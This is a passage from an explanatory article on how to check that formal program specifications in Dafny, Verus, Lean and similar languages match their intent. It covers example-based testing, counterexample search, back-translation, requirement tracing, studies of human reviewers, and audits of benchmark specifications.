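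Some teams now shorten that list by proving properties of the compiled program, so they no longer have to trust the compiler or a model of the source language. But they still have to trust a model of the processor and of how Linux runs programs. Keles also thinks the parts of a program closest to its users, such as the interface, have no general definition of correctness to prove.

A small experiment supports his view that people judge single cases well. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs and has the user say which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", a user might reject [2, 2] as the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], establishing that the result should have no repeats. Fifteen professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it.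 They were judging code rather than specifications, but examples can also test a specification.

### Running a postcondition on right and wrong outputs

A postcondition should be either true or false for a particular input and output. If a tool can turn it into a program, people can test it like any other program.

This example adapts one from Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*. The task is to find the first position of k in a sorted array, or −1 if k is absent. Here is a candidate postcondition in Python:

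```
def accepts(a, k, pos):
    if pos == -1:
        return all(x != k for x in a)
    return 0 <= pos < len(a) and a[pos] == k
```

For the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the right answer is 1, counting from 0:

| Output | Right? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | No | No |
| −1 | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |

The last row shows that the postcondition is too weak. It requires the entry at `pos` to be 20, but not to be the first 20. Adding `and all(x != k for x in a[:pos])` to the last line fixes this. Position 3 now fails because the entries before it include 20, while position 1 still passes because the only earlier entry is 10.

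Testing only the correct output would not have exposed the fault, since both versions accept it. When Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications written by GPT-5.3 Codex, about 77% accepted every test case they should have accepted, but only 58% also rejected every one they should have rejected.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, used the same idea to check the specifications in a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems for Verus. Their tool, Post2Exe, translates a Verus postcondition into a Rust program. The procedure has four steps:

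1. Generate valid inputs and run a trusted solution on them to get right outputs.
2. Collect wrong outputs, about ten for each right one. Some come from AI-written solutions with plausible bugs, some from small automatic edits to the code, and the rest from direct changes to the right outputs.
3. Translate the postcondition and run it on the wrong outputs.
4. Revise any postcondition that accepts one.

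Post2Exe could translate 854 of the postconditions, and 60 of those were too weak, although experts had already reviewed the benchmark's specifications. One of the 60 was for the problem of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or returning −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or at least 0, so it accepted [−9, −8].

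The quality of the wrong outputs matters a lot. Agarwal and colleagues took many of theirs from Codeforces, a competition site where contestants try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs. When an attack succeeds, the broken program's answer is a realistic wrong output. These attacks exposed faulty specifications that the site's official tests had missed.

### Testing a specification with the verifier

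Some postconditions can't run as programs, but a verifier may still be able to check them on an example. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, replaces a Dafny method's body with a single fixed answer and asks Dafny whether that answer meets the contract. Here is a simplified version, using GPT-4's weak contract for the elements that two lists share:

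```
method SharedElements(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  requires a == [3, 4, 5, 6] && b == [5, 7, 4, 10]
  ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
{
  r := [4];
}
```

The right answer is [4, 5] in either order, yet the contract also allows [4]. The author then tries other wrong answers:

| Wrong answer | Allowed? | Reason |
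|---|---|---|
| [4] | Yes | 4 is in both lists |
| [5] | Yes | 5 is in both lists |
| [6] | No | 6 is not in the second list |
| [4, 4, 5] | No | 4 occurs twice |
| [4, 5, 10] | No | 10 is not in the first list |

The contract rejects three of the five, which gives it a score of 0.6, the same score Lahiri's tool gave it. Changing `==>` to `<==>` in the first postcondition makes it require every shared element to appear, so [4] and [5] fail as well.

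Lahiri applied the tool to 64 of 153 Dafny specifications that people had labelled wrong, weak or strong. The scores mostly agreed with the labels, but at least three "strong" specifications were too weak. One described a function that should return the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that no difference exceed the result, so for the list [2, 9, 4] it would accept 100 as well as 7.

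Three other "strong" specifications failed on outputs that were supposed to be right, but the examples were wrong because people had made mistakes when copying them from Python. One example listed the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. A failed test therefore shows only that the specification and the example disagree, and someone who knows what the code is meant to do has to decide which to fix.

A failure can also mean that the solver could not find a proof. Lahiri reduces the risk of misreading a failure by first checking that Dafny accepts the right output. If Dafny then fails on a wrong output that differs by one value, the specification is probably rejecting that value.

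Dafny programmers can do something similar without a special tool by writing a test method that calls the program and asserts the expected answer. The assertion fails if the contract is too weak, as the one about `AbsoluteValue(3)` did. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes such tests as effective at revealing incomplete postconditions.

### How much the examples miss

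One objection to using examples is that they cover only some cases, which is the weakness of testing that proofs were meant to overcome. The delivery contract is wrong only for a total of $50.00, so a tester who tried $20, $49 and $80 would miss the error.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 7,081 AI-written Verus programs that had passed verification, each with its own AI-written contract. Examples exposed a fault in 23.6% of them. Another 4,749 passed every available example, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of their contracts equivalent to the benchmark's reference contracts. The other contracts were not necessarily wrong, because the solver may have failed to find a proof or the reference may have been faulty.

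Wang and colleagues also made 943 small changes to contracts that were known to match the reference. The examples caught 82% of the changes. They missed one that deleted the requirement N > 0, because every invalid input in the tests also broke another requirement. They also missed all 72 changes that made a postcondition too strong, because the program's outputs happened to satisfy the stronger postcondition too.

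So failing an example is strong evidence of a problem, though passing them all is only weak evidence that the specification is complete. Examples are also more useful here than in ordinary testing, because the proof deals with bugs in the code and the examples only have to expose mistakes in the specification. Many of these mistakes affect a large number of inputs. Any array in which k occurs twice could have exposed the missing "first" in the search example.

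### Searching for counterexamples

A tool can also look for revealing cases by itself. yamafaktory's tool uses Plausible, a Lean library that tries many values to find one that makes a statement false. Given the claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged, it returns the list [0, 1], whose reverse is [1, 0]. Nobody has to write a proof, and the result is as easy to judge as a bug report.

A direct search for counterexamples finds only false statements, and a specification that is too weak is usually true of the program. To find such a weakness, the reviewer has to state a property that should follow from the specification and search for a case where it does not. For example, any two accepted outputs of an integer sort should be equal if they come from the same input. The version that compares only sets and lengths fails this test on [3, 3, 1], because it accepts both [1, 3, 3] and [1,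 1, 3].

Wang and colleagues describe a flawed contract that this method would catch. The program should return the shortest list in a collection, but the contract requires only that the result have the same length as that list. For a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. A reviewer who searched for an accepted result outside the collection would find the flaw quickly, but would first have to think of searching for one.

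### Translating the specification back into English

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to compare a specification with the original request. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the request. Another compares the translation with the request and reports any difference in meaning.

In one of their examples, the request is to remove the front element of an array. The Dafny contract is `a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`, where `a` is the input and `c` the output. For [7, 8, 9], this contract requires [7, 8], but the right answer is [8, 9]. The first model wrote that the result contains all elements except the last, and the second flagged that the request was to remove the first element.

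The translator is not shown the request because a model that has just seen "remove the front element" tends to read that meaning into the contract. Showing it the request lowered the average accuracy on right and wrong specifications by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points. The two-model method scored 93% on Dafny contracts and 88% on Lean theorems, but these scores are not a fair comparison of the languages because the Dafny tasks were textbook programs and the Lean tasks were competition mathematics. Even on Dafny, the method accepted about 5% of the wrong contracts and rejected about 8% of the right ones.

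Other researchers translate the English version back into formal logic and check that the two formal versions are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient, and *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that this kind of check is not always reliable. The delivery contract translates perfectly into English ("Delivery is free above $50") and back, so the check would miss its mistake. Comparing the translation with the original advertisement, as Amster and colleagues would, could reveal it.

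A harder problem is that a model may repeat its own mistake when it checks its own work. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed their tests, and it approved 49. Taking the most common of several answers does not necessarily help either. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, a model wrote a correct specification five times, but it wrote the same wrong one, which always allowed −1, eight times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

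To solve this, they have the model write the specification in two artificial languages, built for each task so that a formula in one cannot have the same structure in the other. They accept the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on another. A model is less likely to repeat a mistake if it has to express the idea differently. But both versions start from the same English request, so the model can misread it the same way both times, and someone who knows the intent still has to decide what "remove duplicates" means.

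### Tracing each clause to a written requirement

None of these checks will reliably notice that a whole requirement is missing, since no clause exists to test or translate. Duvet, a tool from AWS Labs, addresses this by linking code to a requirements document. It collects the sentences that contain words such as MUST and SHOULD, and programmers quote each sentence in a comment beside the code that implements it. The same comments could go in a Dafny contract:

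```
  //= requirements.md#delivery
  //# Orders of $50 or more MUST have free delivery.
  ensures fee == 0 <==> total > 5000
```

Duvet then reports which requirements have matching code or tests. A programmer can mark a requirement as a deliberate exception or as work for later. Duvet can also save a summary of the links and make an automated check fail if they change without approval. If someone had written down what lean-zip's archive code should do, such a report might have drawn attention to that code, which had no theorems.

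Duvet does not check that a clause means the same as the sentence it quotes, so it would report the delivery requirement as covered. But the two lines are now next to each other, so a reviewer is much more likely to notice that "$50 or more" has become "more than $50".

Some requirements can't be written as formal clauses. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (Matsakis, 2026) gives the example of a warning that must be displayed prominently. Matsakis's tool makes an AI agent write an evidence file for each requirement, with its reasons and the code and tests it relied on. An automated check fails if that material changes, so the agent has to reconsider. No tool checks the reasons, but a person or another agent can review them later.

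### PDD Kit

GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a prototype built with Microsoft Research. PDD stands for "proof-driven development". Its designers want to avoid what they call "vibe verification", in which a model writes itself a nearly vacuous specification. People therefore approve a plain-language account of the intent before the proof begins:

1. The team describes what it wants, for example "Only admin accounts get admin tokens."
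2. The kit reads the existing code and asks about unclear points on decision cards. It records the answers in a document called an intent artifact.
3. Two reviewers approve the plan.
4. The kit turns the parts that it can formalize into Verus contracts, and Verus checks the agent's code against them.
5. Tests cover the rest, such as third-party cryptography, and a language model looks for gaps. Gaps go back to the coding agent, while contradictions in the specification go back to the team as new decisions.

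Each result's label shows whether it rests on a proof or on tests. GitHub Next says that users need no background in formal methods. But most users can't read the Verus contracts, so they have to trust that the contracts match the document they approved. They also rely on Verus and the compiler, on the tests for everything outside the proof, and on the kit to ask about the right things. For example, no card will mention orders for exactly $50 if nobody thinks of them.

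The approved sentence can also be too weak. In Verus, the example about admin tokens might become:

```
ensures token.is_admin ==> account.is_admin
```

This is a faithful translation, but a function that never issues an admin token satisfies it and locks administrators out. The English sentence has the same gap, so comparing the two would not reveal it. An example might reveal it, if reviewers had to answer a question on a card about what should happen when an administrator logs in.

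### Which specifications can be tested

The choice of language matters again here because some conditions are much easier to test than others. A default Liquid Haskell condition such as `0 <= i && i < len xs` has no quantifiers, so a program can evaluate it as soon as it has values for `i` and `xs`. Restricted specifications therefore have an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's reading ability. They lose it if the condition uses an undefined measure, such as `original` in the packet example.

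Conditions with "for all" can also run if they cover a limited range. The Dafny predicate `Ascending` looks only at positions in the sequence, so a program can check every pair. Lean can evaluate the sorting requirement on a particular case too:

```
#eval decide ([1, 1, 3].Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ [1, 1, 3].Perm [3, 3, 1])
```

The answer is `false`, because the permutation clause fails.

Trouble starts when deciding a single case means checking infinitely many values. Suppose a compressor must return the shortest possible encoding of a message `m`:

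```
ensures decode(r) == m
ensures forall c :: decode(c) == m ==> |r| <= |c|
```

The second line covers every sequence of bytes `c`, so a program can't try them all. The author can limit the search to sequences shorter than `r`, since no others could break the requirement. If `r` is 3 bytes long, there are 65,793 shorter sequences, which a computer can check easily. If it is 10 bytes long, there are more than 10²¹, which is too many to check. A condition about every possible function, such as that no other strategy would win more often, is usually even harder to check exhaustively. A tester can then only try a few alternatives and hope that one exposes a mistake.

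Xie and colleagues ran into this limit with Verus. Post2Exe could not translate 152 postconditions, sometimes because a quantifier had no bounds or ranged over whole sequences. Two experts read each of these and found 13 more that were too weak. The share that Post2Exe could not translate rose from 5% for easy LeetCode problems to 18% for hard ones, so testing was least available for the problems whose postconditions were probably also the hardest to read.

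Authors can often avoid the problem by wording the specification differently. A definition of a prime number might cover every integer that could divide it, but a test of 97 only needs to try the numbers from 2 to 96. Agarwal and colleagues found that for at least 86% of their problems, some model had written a runnable specification that passed every test. In Lean, an author can keep the familiar definition for readers, run the bounded one on examples, and prove that the two are equivalent.

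## Whether people can spot a wrong specification by reading it

Researchers have rarely tested their common claim that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, which describes behaviour over time with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They found no tests on anyone but the papers' own authors, so they asked 62 adults to judge rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid.

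### Rules that allow a loss

Here is a simplified rule of this kind. The robot wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes within one square of an opponent:

```
always[0,20] (distance > 1)  and  eventually[0,30] (at goal)
```

The brackets give the steps each part applies to. A robot that follows this rule can win, but it can also lose by passing right next to an opponent at step 25 before reaching the goal at step 30. Like the sorting postcondition that accepts [1, 1, 3], the rule allows a result that nobody wants.

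Each participant judged 30 combinations of a rule and a starting position, answering that the rule always leads to a win, that it allows a loss, or that no plan can satisfy it. Siu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 45%. Half of the combinations in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually judged valid rules correctly but tended to misjudge rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that some people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer who only checked that a postcondition accepts the right output would approve almost any weak one, because it accepts the right output as well as wrong ones.

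Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods. Familiarity correlated with somewhat higher scores (0.28), but these 13 were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A team therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which reviews to repeat.

Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. The result also makes programmers' reports that they find refinement types easier to review weaker evidence, because people can prefer a format without making fewer mistakes in it.

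*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge rules better when they have to support their answers with examples. Some of the 55 participants only read the rules. Others had to draw three winning runs that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing run that obeyed it before calling it invalid. One group also learned immediately whether each run obeyed the rule.

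| Group | Accuracy | Average time for ten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Participants took roughly twice as long when they drew runs, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The overall accuracy of 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because this time there were only two possible answers and guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the tendency to approve invalid rules did not clearly reappear.

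Examples helped the developers who used TiCoder, which picks out revealing cases for them, but Hurley and colleagues' participants had to think of the cases themselves. Without feedback, 34% of the runs they drew broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. People who wrongly approved a rule that allowed a loss had often drawn runs that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but had not found a run that obeyed it and ended in a loss.

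One participant imagined the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A reviewer can read a postcondition the same way, by imagining a programmer trying to satisfy it with the least useful program possible. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, do better than formal-methods experts. They also suggest tools that show edge cases automatically.

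*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a system in which users label example runs as acceptable or not, without having to read or write a formula. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it. The method can start from millions of candidates, but it depends on correct labels.

### From temporal logic to contracts

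The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to Dafny or Lean. Many of the participants were complete novices, the game was new to all of them, and a sorting contract has no time intervals to track. But a reviewer of a contract has the same underlying task of deciding whether everything it allows is acceptable.

Kaufman and Murali's experiment is closer, since programmers judged postconditions written in Python. These programmers also did much worse on incorrect postconditions than on correct ones, so the familiar notation did not prevent the problem.

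Siu and colleagues also summarise older studies of Z, a specification language that describes a program's states and operations using sets and logic. Z is closer to a Dafny contract than temporal logic is. In one study, students on a verification course were right 89% of the time about symbols, but only 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

In another study, computer scientists trained in Z sometimes relied on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to things in the real world. Helpful names therefore carry a risk, because a reader who sees `Ascending` or `withdraw` may reason from the word's usual meaning instead of its definition. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, so courses alone may not produce good reviewers quickly.

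### What Dafny reviewers read first

Experiments with strangers and toy problems leave out the precautions professionals take. For *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who had worked on Dafny projects of more than 500 lines, including file systems, cryptography and authorization software. Ten of them used code review.

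Reviewers generally gave the specification the most attention, followed by the implementation and then the Java, Go or other code that Dafny generates from it. One said review was the only time to check whether preconditions and postconditions are strong enough. Another read only what Dafny assumes without checking, such as contracts for external libraries. The reviewers skipped proofs because Dafny had already checked them. One said "there is no need to look over somebody else's proof", but made an exception for proofs that would be hard to maintain and asked the author to add a comment or an assertion.

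Reviews were long even when reviewers skipped the proofs. A single change could alter the specification, the implementation with its proof, and the generated code, so reviewers had about three times as much to check as usual. Two participants also complained that proof annotations are mixed in with the code, which makes methods longer and harder to read. A Lean author can avoid this by putting theorems in a separate file.

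Mugnier and colleagues divide the participants into two groups. "Formal-first" developers came from formal methods and focused on specifications when they reviewed. "Engineering-first" developers were experienced software engineers who had taken up verification later, and they focused on the code that would run. Focusing on the code is sensible if the generated code could be wrong, and one participant found such an error when a test failed on a verified routine. But two reviewers with these different habits can approve the same change after one has read mainly the specification and the other mainly the code.

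Participants did not trust reading alone. Six used tests to compare the specification with an existing program or with expected behaviour. One team tested its verified program on large numbers of generated inputs, then ran it alongside the old system on real data. Over several months, the team found seven or eight more cases where the two disagreed. In another project, someone changed a library but not the contract that described it, and Dafny's proofs continued to rely on the old contract.

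Some teams also made specifications easier to review. Two participants used Duvet to link specification clauses to written requirements, and another kept the main properties in a few predicates that summed up the theorem in half a page. A different participant warned that a specification that closely follows the code is as likely to contain a bug as the code.

These are self-reports, mostly from people who had chosen Dafny. They describe how experienced reviewers divide their attention, but they don't measure how many wrong specifications those reviewers miss.

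### A precondition that nothing needs

Four of the participants described a warning sign that a reviewer can look for without knowing the requirement: a precondition that the proof doesn't need. One of them gave the example of a discount function, simplified here:

```
method ApplyDiscount(x: real, percent: real) returns (res: real)
  requires 0.0 <= x
  requires 0.0 <= percent
  requires percent <= 100.0
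  ensures 0.0 <= res
{
  res := x * (percent / 100.0);
}
```

(The real method also needs a hint before Dafny can prove anything about the multiplication.)

Suppose the reviewer deletes the line that limits `percent` to 100. With x = 80 and a percentage of 150, the result is 120, which still satisfies the postcondition that the result is at least 0. Every larger percentage satisfies it too, so nothing in the contract depends on the limit. The author probably included the limit to stop the result from exceeding x, but no postcondition requires this. Adding `ensures res <= x` makes the limit necessary, because 120 is more than 80.

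The participant concluded from this that one should generally start with the postcondition, make it "as tight as possible", and then look for the most permissive precondition under which it still holds. By this rule, if that precondition seems too permissive, the postcondition is too weak.

The order matters because a reviewer who only repairs the mismatch can stop too early. For 25% off a price of 80, the method returns the discount, 20, but someone who reads the name `ApplyDiscount` may expect the new price, 60. The repaired contract accepts both because both are between 0 and 80. With a tight postcondition, `res == x * percent / 100.0`, the reader could see which one the method returns.

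With that exact formula alone, the limit on `percent` is again unnecessary, because the formula also works for 150%. The reviewer must then ask whether the shop should ever allow such a discount. An unneeded precondition is therefore a reason to ask the author about it, though the contract may be fine.

Software can do the first step by deleting each precondition in turn and rerunning the verifier. In Lean, the equivalent sign is a hypothesis that the proof never uses, which Lean normally warns about. Neither dependent types nor refinement types have an advantage here.

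### Studies of writing and proving

Most studies of people using these languages measure how well they write specifications or proofs. For example, in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave seven master's students six Dafny tasks each. The students had to write the missing contracts and proof annotations, and the verifier checked the results against tests. They succeeded on 85.7% of tasks with an AI assistant and 42.1% without it. They did not have to read a finished contract and decide whether it was right.

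Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, gave 14 master's students one Dafny problem to solve with ChatGPT and one to solve without it. The students averaged 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without. In half of each problem, they implemented a complete contract they were given, and in the other half they also had to write the contract. Without ChatGPT, they scored 9.90 on the first half and 8.82 on the second, so having a contract to read helped them little. But all the supplied contracts were correct, so the study didn't test whether students could spot a wrong one.

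Research on proof assistants concentrates on building proofs:

- Shi, Torczon and colleagues (2025), in *QED in Context*, watched 30 people do their everyday work in Rocq and Lean.
- *Enhancing Proof Assistant Error Messages with Hints* (2025) tested Agda error messages on 70 students. With hints, more of their submissions compiled.
- *LeanSide* (2026) reports on students who wrote proofs in ordinary language for a system to check through Lean. None knew enough Lean to write even a simple proof. The researchers invited those who had never opened the panel with the Lean code to do so once.

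In a month-long study of Rocq users, more than 75% of proof attempts led people to rewrite their initial definitions or specifications. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a later study of experts in F* and Verus, cites this result and reports a similar pattern. Trying to prove something has been one way people discover that they stated it badly, and they lose that experience when an AI model does the proving.

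The Liquid Haskell study by Gamboa and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people can find errors in refinement types. In the final exercise, newcomers received a function that rotates a queue, an English description of its properties and a wrong type, which they had to correct. They knew in advance that the type contained an error, which a reviewer normally doesn't know.

One participant read the code first and thought it was faulty because, when the first list was empty, the function used only the first element of the second list and ignored the rest. The specification helped the participant understand the code. Its precondition requires the second list to have exactly one more element than the first, so when the first list is empty, the second has only one element. Another participant, after a successful check, went back to see whether the conditions were strong enough, which is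 a good habit in any of these languages. The researchers did not design the study to measure how common each difficulty is, so it provides no detection rate.

### An experiment that could compare the families

There seems to be no published experiment that compares how well people find errors in refinement types, contracts and dependent types. The main requirement for one would be to plant the same errors in every language. Some possibilities are:

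| Requirement | Planted error | Case that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only valid positions in a list | `i <= len` in place of `i < len` | Position 3 in a list of three, counting from 0 |
| Sort a list | Same set and length, not same counts | [1, 1, 3] for the input [3, 3, 1] |
| Return the price after a discount | Result only has to be between 0 and the old price | 20 for 25% off 80 |
| Return the first of the longest strings | Precondition that no string occurs twice | No guarantee for ["a", "a"] |

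The last one adapts a mistake an AI model made in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). The model's Rocq specification required every position where the result occurs to be no later than every position where any longest string occurs. In ["a", "a"], the result "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0, which no program can satisfy. A failed proof would expose that. If the model then added a precondition excluding repeated strings, the proof could succeed, and a reader would have to notice the precondition.

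Researchers could also plant errors copied from faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that models sometimes write specifications that repeat a program's mistake, even when also given the correct requirement in English.

The first three errors can be expressed in Liquid Haskell's default logic. The last would mainly be useful for comparing Dafny with Lean. Each Lean specification should come in two versions, one in the function's type and one as a separate theorem, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the logic or the layout caused a difference in the results.

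Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to a language and give them equal training. They can't do either with experts, so they would have to match experts by years of experience, the factor that mattered most in the studies of Z. About half of the specifications should be correct, because a reader who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anyone who rejects a specification should also have to give a case that it handles wrongly, so that lucky guesses don't count. Researchers would mainly measure the share of errors found, the number of false alarms and the time taken. Another group should review the code without a specification, to show whether reading the specification saves any effort.

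Such a study needs many readers to detect a small difference. If people find 50% of the errors in one language and 60% in another, a standard calculation gives about 385 judgments of wrong specifications per language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each reader judges ten specifications, five of them wrong, the study needs at least 77 readers per language. Finding that many experienced users would be difficult, given that Mugnier and colleagues recruited 14 for Dafny. Detecting a difference between 50% and 70% would take only about 18 readers per language, so a small study could at least detect a large advantage for either family.

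## How often accepted specifications turn out to be wrong

Experiments with readers are rare, but researchers have rechecked hundreds of specifications that people had already approved and counted the wrong ones. Most of these audits cover benchmarks, which are sets of programming problems for testing AI models. Each problem comes with a reference specification that is supposed to be right. The people who write a benchmark have expertise, time and a written description to compare each specification with, so they should catch more mistakes than a busy reviewer.

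The highest error rate is for specifications written in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports "arguably erroneous" reference specifications for 80 of the 161 problems in CLEVER, a benchmark adapted from HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises.

### How CLEVER accepts a specification

CLEVER gives a model an English description and asks for a Lean specification. The specification counts as correct only if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference, which a person wrote. With simpler names, the theorem to prove is:

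```
theorem same_meaning :
    ∀ f, (∀ x, Generated f x) ↔ (∀ x, Reference f x) := ...
```

`f` is any program that might solve the problem, `x` is an input, and `↔` means "if and only if". So the theorem is that a program meets the model's specification on every input exactly when it meets the reference on every input. In a separate step, the model writes a program and proves that it meets the reference.

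CLEVER's equivalence test is strict if the reference specification is right, but if the reference is wrong, the test rejects correct specifications and accepts any that repeat the mistake. It also accepts two otherwise unrelated specifications when no program can satisfy either one, because both sides of the `↔` are then false for every `f`. Claude proved two such equivalences during the audit. Comparing the specifications on each input separately would fix this.

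### How the audit worked

Sosso and colleagues gave every problem to three AI agents, one each running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote a specification from the description without seeing the reference, then tried to prove the two equivalent. An agent that judged this impossible had to report whether one of the specifications was wrong or both were reasonable readings of the description, and support its answer with an argument or counterexample.

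Each problem received one verdict, based on Claude's answers. Besides the 80 faulty references, 13 problems had descriptions that could be read differently from the reference, and four were impossible to solve because of other parts of the benchmark. One of those four in effect required a proof of the Collatz conjecture. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

Claude blamed the reference, or a definition the reference used, in 81 problems. At least one of the other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, also blamed the reference in 77 of them, although their answers did not affect the verdicts.

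Trying to prove a program correct was a much less effective way to find the errors. Claude noticed 44 of the 81 errors this way, but for 34 others it wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. This happened with 13 of the 17 specifications whose error made them weaker, and so easier to satisfy, compared with 21 of the other 64. CLEVER included complete proofs for only four problems, so most of the references had not been checked even this way.

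### What was wrong with them

Sosso and colleagues sorted the errors into 12 types, of which these were the most common:

| Error | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning | 21 | A cipher specification describes decryption instead of encryption |
| Condition required instead of assumed | 15 | The specification requires its input to be positive |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | Lean groups the parts of a formula in an unintended way |
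| Missing constraint | 8 | A sum of positive even numbers may also include 0 |

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 are attributed to the way the author wrote the requirement in Lean and 34 to errors of meaning. Two have both kinds of fault.

The second row of the table is easy to misread in a formula. Suppose a program should return the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by p. This is a simplified version of the mistake:

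```
0 < p ∧ result = 2 ^ n % p
```

A program can't control its input. If someone calls it with p = 0, the formula is false whatever the result, so no program can satisfy the specification. Replacing `∧` with `→` fixes this, because the formula then restricts the result only when p is positive.

Missing parentheses can have the opposite effect. This line is modelled on CLEVER's problem about the area of a triangle with base `a` and height `h`:

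```
a = 0 → area = 0 ∧ a ≠ 0 → 2 * area = a * h
```

Lean groups `∧` before `→`, so the line is a single rule, although it looks like two, one for a base of 0 and one for every other base. It means "if a = 0, then if area = 0 and a ≠ 0, the formula holds". Since `a` cannot be both 0 and not 0, the formula never has to hold. For a base of 3 and a height of 4, the line accepts an area of 1,000 as well as the correct 6. CLEVER's own version left the area unconstrained whenever the base was not 0.

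### What "arguably" covers

Nobody would defend a cipher specification that decrypts. Other cases depend on how much a reader expects the description to imply.

One problem asks for a string with upper and lower case swapped. The reference specification requires each output letter to have the opposite case from the input letter in the same position, but doesn't require it to be the same letter. It would accept "zABCD" for "Hello". Sosso and colleagues count this among the 80 errors, but elsewhere they call it an "uncommon but defensible reading".

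Another problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. For [3, −1, 2], the reference specification accepts [2, 3] as well as [3, 2]. They call this a reasonable reading of the problem, but Feng, Kafle and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, list the same specification as too weak.

Many of the errors affect only unusual inputs, such as an empty string or a modulus of 0. Such an error can make a specification impossible to satisfy, but a user might never notice it. The CLEVER team agreed with the audit, which makes it hard to dismiss, though the exact count of 80 depends on what one counts as an error.

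### A smaller count from random tests

Feng and colleagues also checked CLEVER, using a tool that makes small random changes to a known correct output and tests whether the specification accepts the result. The tool found problems in only 18 of the 161 entries, and 14 of those 18 are also among the 80. It relied on the benchmark's own test cases, so it could miss errors that affect only other inputs.

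Feng and colleagues also examined Verina, the set of 189 Lean tasks mentioned earlier. At least two members of Ye's team had reviewed each task. For almost every correct example, the team had also created at least three bad ones by changing the input or output, and checked that the specification rejected them. Even so, Feng and colleagues found 16 faulty specifications, 12 of them too weak. Random tests found 13 of the 16 in nine minutes, whereas trying to prove the reference specifications equivalent to AI-written ones took about eight hours. Ye's team has acknowledged and fixed 15 of the 16.

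A model's failures on a benchmark are a poor substitute for an audit like this. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examined 469 recorded failures of AI-written specifications on Verina and found that 357 came with errors in the testing software. A model may also fail because the reference is at fault, so *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of larger programs, lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy.

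### Dafny contracts that people had labelled strong

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparable evidence for contracts. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for each valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a contract is weak, their tool finds a second program that also passes verification and an input for which the two programs give different results.

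One example is a method that should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its only postcondition is:

```
  ensures result >= 0
```

If the only rung is at height 463 and the largest allowed step is 1, the right answer is 462, but a method that always returns 0 also passes verification.

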